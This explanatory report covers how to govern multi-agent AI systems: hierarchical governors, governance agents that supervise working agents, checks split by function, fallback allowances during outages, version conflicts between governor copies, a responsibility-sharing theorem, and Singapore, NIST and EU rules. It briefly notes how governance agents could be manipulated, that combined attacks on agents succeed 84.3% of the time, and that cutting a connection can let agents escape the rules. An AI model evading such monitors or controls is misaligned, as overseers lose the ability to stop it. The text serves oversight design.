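| How others can capture or deceive it | One break-in or bad rule affects everything | An agent in the middle can mislead those above and below | False identities, collusion or shared blind spots |

Queueing for a central governor can cause more delay than the distance to it. If the governor needs 1 millisecond per decision and a digger cuts a cable that carries 2,000 lines, the last customer waits 2 seconds. Devices that decide for themselves can all switch at the same time. But if each device also chose its own new backup route, hundreds might pick the same spare cable, much as the four agents earlier all moved to the empty server. The new routes therefore need to be chosen by a governor that has information about more than one line.

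In the hierarchy, each device therefore switches by itself, and a management agent for that part of the network finds the new route. Agents above it coordinate several such areas. Sifakis and colleagues assign decisions by how frequent and urgent an event is. If ageing equipment slowly raises a line's delay from 6 to 9.5 milliseconds, and the limit is 10, the management agent has time to compare a new route with a hardware upgrade. Engineers handle rarer, less urgent events that the agents can't, and can take over whenever they think it necessary.

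However, engineers reach individual devices only through the management agent. If that agent fails or an attacker takes it over, engineers could lose the ability to monitor and control the devices, so an operator would need a separate emergency connection. The example of the bank's line illustrates the design but does not test it. Every author except Sifakis works for Huawei, which sells network equipment.

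### Agents that watch agents

In their 2026 conference paper *Governance- and Security-by-Design*, Joshi and Shukla place governance agents inside the system, next to the agents that do the work. Some look for security flaws, others for unfair decisions or opaque reasoning. They can block an action, ask a person or shut the system down. A coordinator settles conflicts between them, so the design combines mutual supervision with a small hierarchy. Governance agents can see the working agents' internal states, which may reveal trouble before an action does. But this placement gives up some of the independence that Oswal and Cadeddu wanted when they put the governor outside the agents.

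Joshi and Shukla report that three deployments had fewer safety incidents than with external monitoring: 40% fewer in healthcare diagnostics, 35% fewer in financial risk assessment and 45% fewer in legal document analysis. They give no incident counts, so a 40% reduction could mean three incidents instead of five or 300 instead of 500. Their laboratory experiments mainly concern code written by GPT-4. When the prompt emphasised efficiency, governance agents cut the share of code with memory faults from 42.7% to 14.4%. This suggests that governance agents can catch faults in one agent's work, but it doesn't test whether they can keep many agents within a shared budget.

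The governance agents or human reviewers had to step in for about 2.4% of decisions. At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day would need 24,000 interventions a day. Joshi and Shukla also acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied whether someone could manipulate the governance agents. This gap is serious because a governance agent built on a language model may fall for the same tricks as the agents it watches. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, cites a benchmark in which combined attacks on agents succeeded 84.3% of the time on average.

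Ruan's own proposal divides authority by function, like a constitutional separation of powers. One branch sets the rules for a task, a second carries it out, and a third checks the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. For a purchase, one component would set the spending limit, another would choose the order, and a third would compare the two before payment. An attacker who controls the purchasing agent would then also have to deceive the checker. This protection is weaker if all three branches use the same model, because they can all make the same mistake. The extra check also adds a delay, which is usually acceptable for a payment but not when a data line is failing.

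Disputes in Ruan's design go to a court-like organisation that runs on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. Ruan concedes that more theory is needed to explain why all participants should accept its rulings. The proposal is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from the foundation behind the platform it describes. Ruan calls its case study of international financial settlement "design-level".

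An operator can combine these arrangements. Devices can make urgent local decisions, one governor can track a shared limit, and a separate checker can examine actions that are hard to undo. The available tests don't show which combination works best, but this one at least assigns each decision to a component with the information and time to make it.

### When agents can't reach the governor

Suppose the three purchasing agents lose contact with their governor on the morning when €10,000 of the budget is left. The company needs to have decided in advance what they may do:

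- Stop: no orders go out. The budget is safe, but the pump for the flooding cellar has to wait. Agents in Oswal and Cadeddu's system would be in this position.
- Allow everything: the pump arrives, but the three agents together overspend. An attacker who can cut the connection can also escape the rules.
- Continue within limits granted in advance: each agent may spend up to €2,000 with approved suppliers until 6 p.m.

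The last option keeps the budget safe only if the governor set the money aside before it lost contact. The governor must count all €6,000 of these allowances as spent until the agents report back, which leaves €4,000 for anyone it can still reach. This applies even after the 6 p.m. deadline, because the deadline limits how long an agent can act on outdated rules, but the governor still doesn't know how much the agents spent.

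Something other than the agents should enforce the allowance, such as a gateway that keeps its own count and still works when the connection to the governor is down. Equal allowances are too small for any of the €6,000 orders, so the company could instead give a single €6,000 allowance to the maintenance agent, whose orders are most likely to be urgent.

The best default depends on what stopping would do. A payment can usually wait, but a network device that stops carrying traffic causes the harm its operator wants to prevent. A better default for such a device is to keep its current settings and its permission to switch to a working route.

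Sifakis and colleagues describe a related safeguard for AI that controls equipment. When a trusted monitor detects a violation of a critical requirement, a switch hands control to a simpler, more reliable system. That system may perform worse, but it only has to keep the service safe until the AI recovers. They warn that quick and smooth handovers are technically difficult. The simpler system also has to run close to the equipment, or one broken link could disable both systems.

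### Two copies with different policies

A company can run several copies of its governor so that one takes over when another fails. The copies then need the same policy as well as the same spending figures. Suppose version 1 of the policy reserves €6,000 of the remaining budget for maintenance and €4,000 for the laboratory. The finance chief reverses the two amounts in version 2. Copy A, which checks maintenance orders, hasn't received the change yet, but copy B, which checks laboratory orders, has:

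| | Maintenance | Laboratory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 everywhere | €6,000 | €4,000 | €10,000 |
| Version 2 everywhere | €4,000 | €6,000 | €10,000 |
| Version 1 at copy A, version 2 at copy B | €6,000 | €6,000 | €12,000 |

Each agent obeys its copy of the governor, and both copies apply their policy correctly, but the company can still overspend by €2,000. Locking or reserving each department's money wouldn't prevent this, because each copy already has accurate figures for the department it checks. An additional rule on total spending would prevent it if both copies checked that rule against the same shared record.

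Even a single governor can make this mistake if maintenance spends €6,000 on Monday and version 2 takes effect on Tuesday. It is safer to change the limits in two steps. First, every copy applies the lower of each department's old and new limits, here €4,000 for both. Second, the laboratory's limit rises to €6,000, but only after every copy has confirmed the lower limits and the governor has checked that maintenance hasn't already spent more than €4,000. If maintenance has spent €5,000, the laboratory can have at most €5,000.

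If one copy is out of reach, the others have to keep the lower limits until it is certain that the unreachable copy can no longer approve orders under version 1. Some delay is unavoidable because, according to the CAP theorem for distributed systems, copies that can't communicate can't all keep answering requests and also guarantee consistent answers.

Each verdict should include the version number of the policy behind it. The enforcement point can then reject verdicts based on outdated versions, including those from a copy restored from an old backup. Auditors also need the number, since the same order can be allowed under one version and forbidden under the next.

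### Can individuals share all the responsibility?

When several agents and people together cause harm, someone has to determine who answers for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem according to which individuals sometimes can't share the responsibility in any legitimate way. In their model, both people and software can bear responsibility, and a legitimate division must meet four conditions:

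- Attributability: only those whose actions affected the outcome bear responsibility for it.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share reaches a set minimum, so that responsibility isn't spread too thinly to matter.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns loops of influence that contain at least one person and one software agent. For example, one agent forecasts demand, a second proposes orders, and a manager's decisions on those orders feed into the next forecast. Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate each agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers. The first is the probability that the agent acts in a way its supervisor wouldn't approve. The second is the share of the agent's beliefs that the supervisor can't infer from the supervisor's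 own beliefs. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the agent's autonomy is 0.72.

Suppose this is the lower of the two agents' values. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can then foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Each member's share can therefore be at most 28%, and the three members together can bear only 84%. Nobody outside the loop affected the outcome, so the other 16% has no bearer. In general, a complete division is impossible when

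n × (1 − a) < 1, which is the same as a > 1 − 1/n

Here n is the number of members in the smallest such loop, and a is the lowest autonomy of any software agent in such a loop. The threshold 1 − 1/n, called the "Accountability Horizon", is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

Above the threshold, individuals can still be answerable for part of the outcome, as they are for 84% in the example. Below it, a complete division of responsibility should exist, but it may leave much of the responsibility with software, which can't pay damages or be fired. In an invented trading system, a is 0.621 and the threshold is 0.667. If the loop consists of one trader and two agents, the trader can bear at most 37.9% of the responsibility, and the software would have to bear the rest.

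The proof also has a gap because it doesn't account for how common an outcome is. Suppose 40% of orders normally arrive late. The manager can then predict a late delivery with a probability of 40% without understanding the agents, even though the theorem's limit is 28%. If the same is true of all three members, their shares can add up to 100%. The main result leaves out the outcome's ordinary probability, although a related formula in the paper's appendix includes it.

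The conditions can contradict each other when harms are rare, even if no AI is involved. A driver who takes a bend too fast might have a 1% chance of crashing. If the driver crashes, the foreseeability condition limits their responsibility to 1%, and no one is responsible for the other 99%. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that a legitimate division exists below the threshold assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 100%.

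In real organisations, people outside the loop can usually affect it too. A director who takes no part in the daily loop may have chosen the agents, set their budget and decided how closely the manager should review them, and so could bear some responsibility for the outcome. The proof that suitable outcomes exist doesn't account for such outside influence. The 3,000 simulated cases don't resolve these problems because, as Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge, they test only whether the model is consistent with itself. No one has yet measured the theorem's kinds of autonomy in a working company.

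The law doesn't always require responsibility to be divided among individuals. Courts can hold several defendants jointly liable, making each liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that nobody can be held accountable for highly autonomous agents. The advice to avoid tight loops is still sensible, because it is easier to reconstruct who influenced whom if agents don't adapt to a reviewer's reactions while the reviewer is still deciding.

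### What public bodies ask for

Singapore launched a framework for companies that use AI agents in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance on responsible deployment, with technical and non-technical measures. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga's summary, organisations should limit risks through design, make humans meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help end users act responsibly.

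According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework also covers organisations that use agents from other companies. Holding the organisation accountable avoids much of the theorem's difficulty, because the organisation answers for the outcome even if it can't divide the blame among its staff and software.

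NIST, the US government's standards agency, is working on common technical rules for AI agents. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets the goal of agents that act securely for their users and work smoothly with other systems. *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, also from NIST, describes support for industry-led standards, including technical meetings and studies of where standards are missing. These plans impose no duties on companies. Common protocols could eventually help governors from different suppliers exchange verdicts and recognise each other's policy versions.

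The EU AI Act goes further and makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them safely. Under Article 26, organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act treats software that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, so these duties would cover the bank's lending agents from the previous section, but probably not an agent that orders laboratory chemicals.

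The Act doesn't prescribe one governor or several. But if staff can stop the lending agents only through a governor that has failed, the bank will struggle to show that they can intervene. The bank has some time to fix this. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit assessment, and the second to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.
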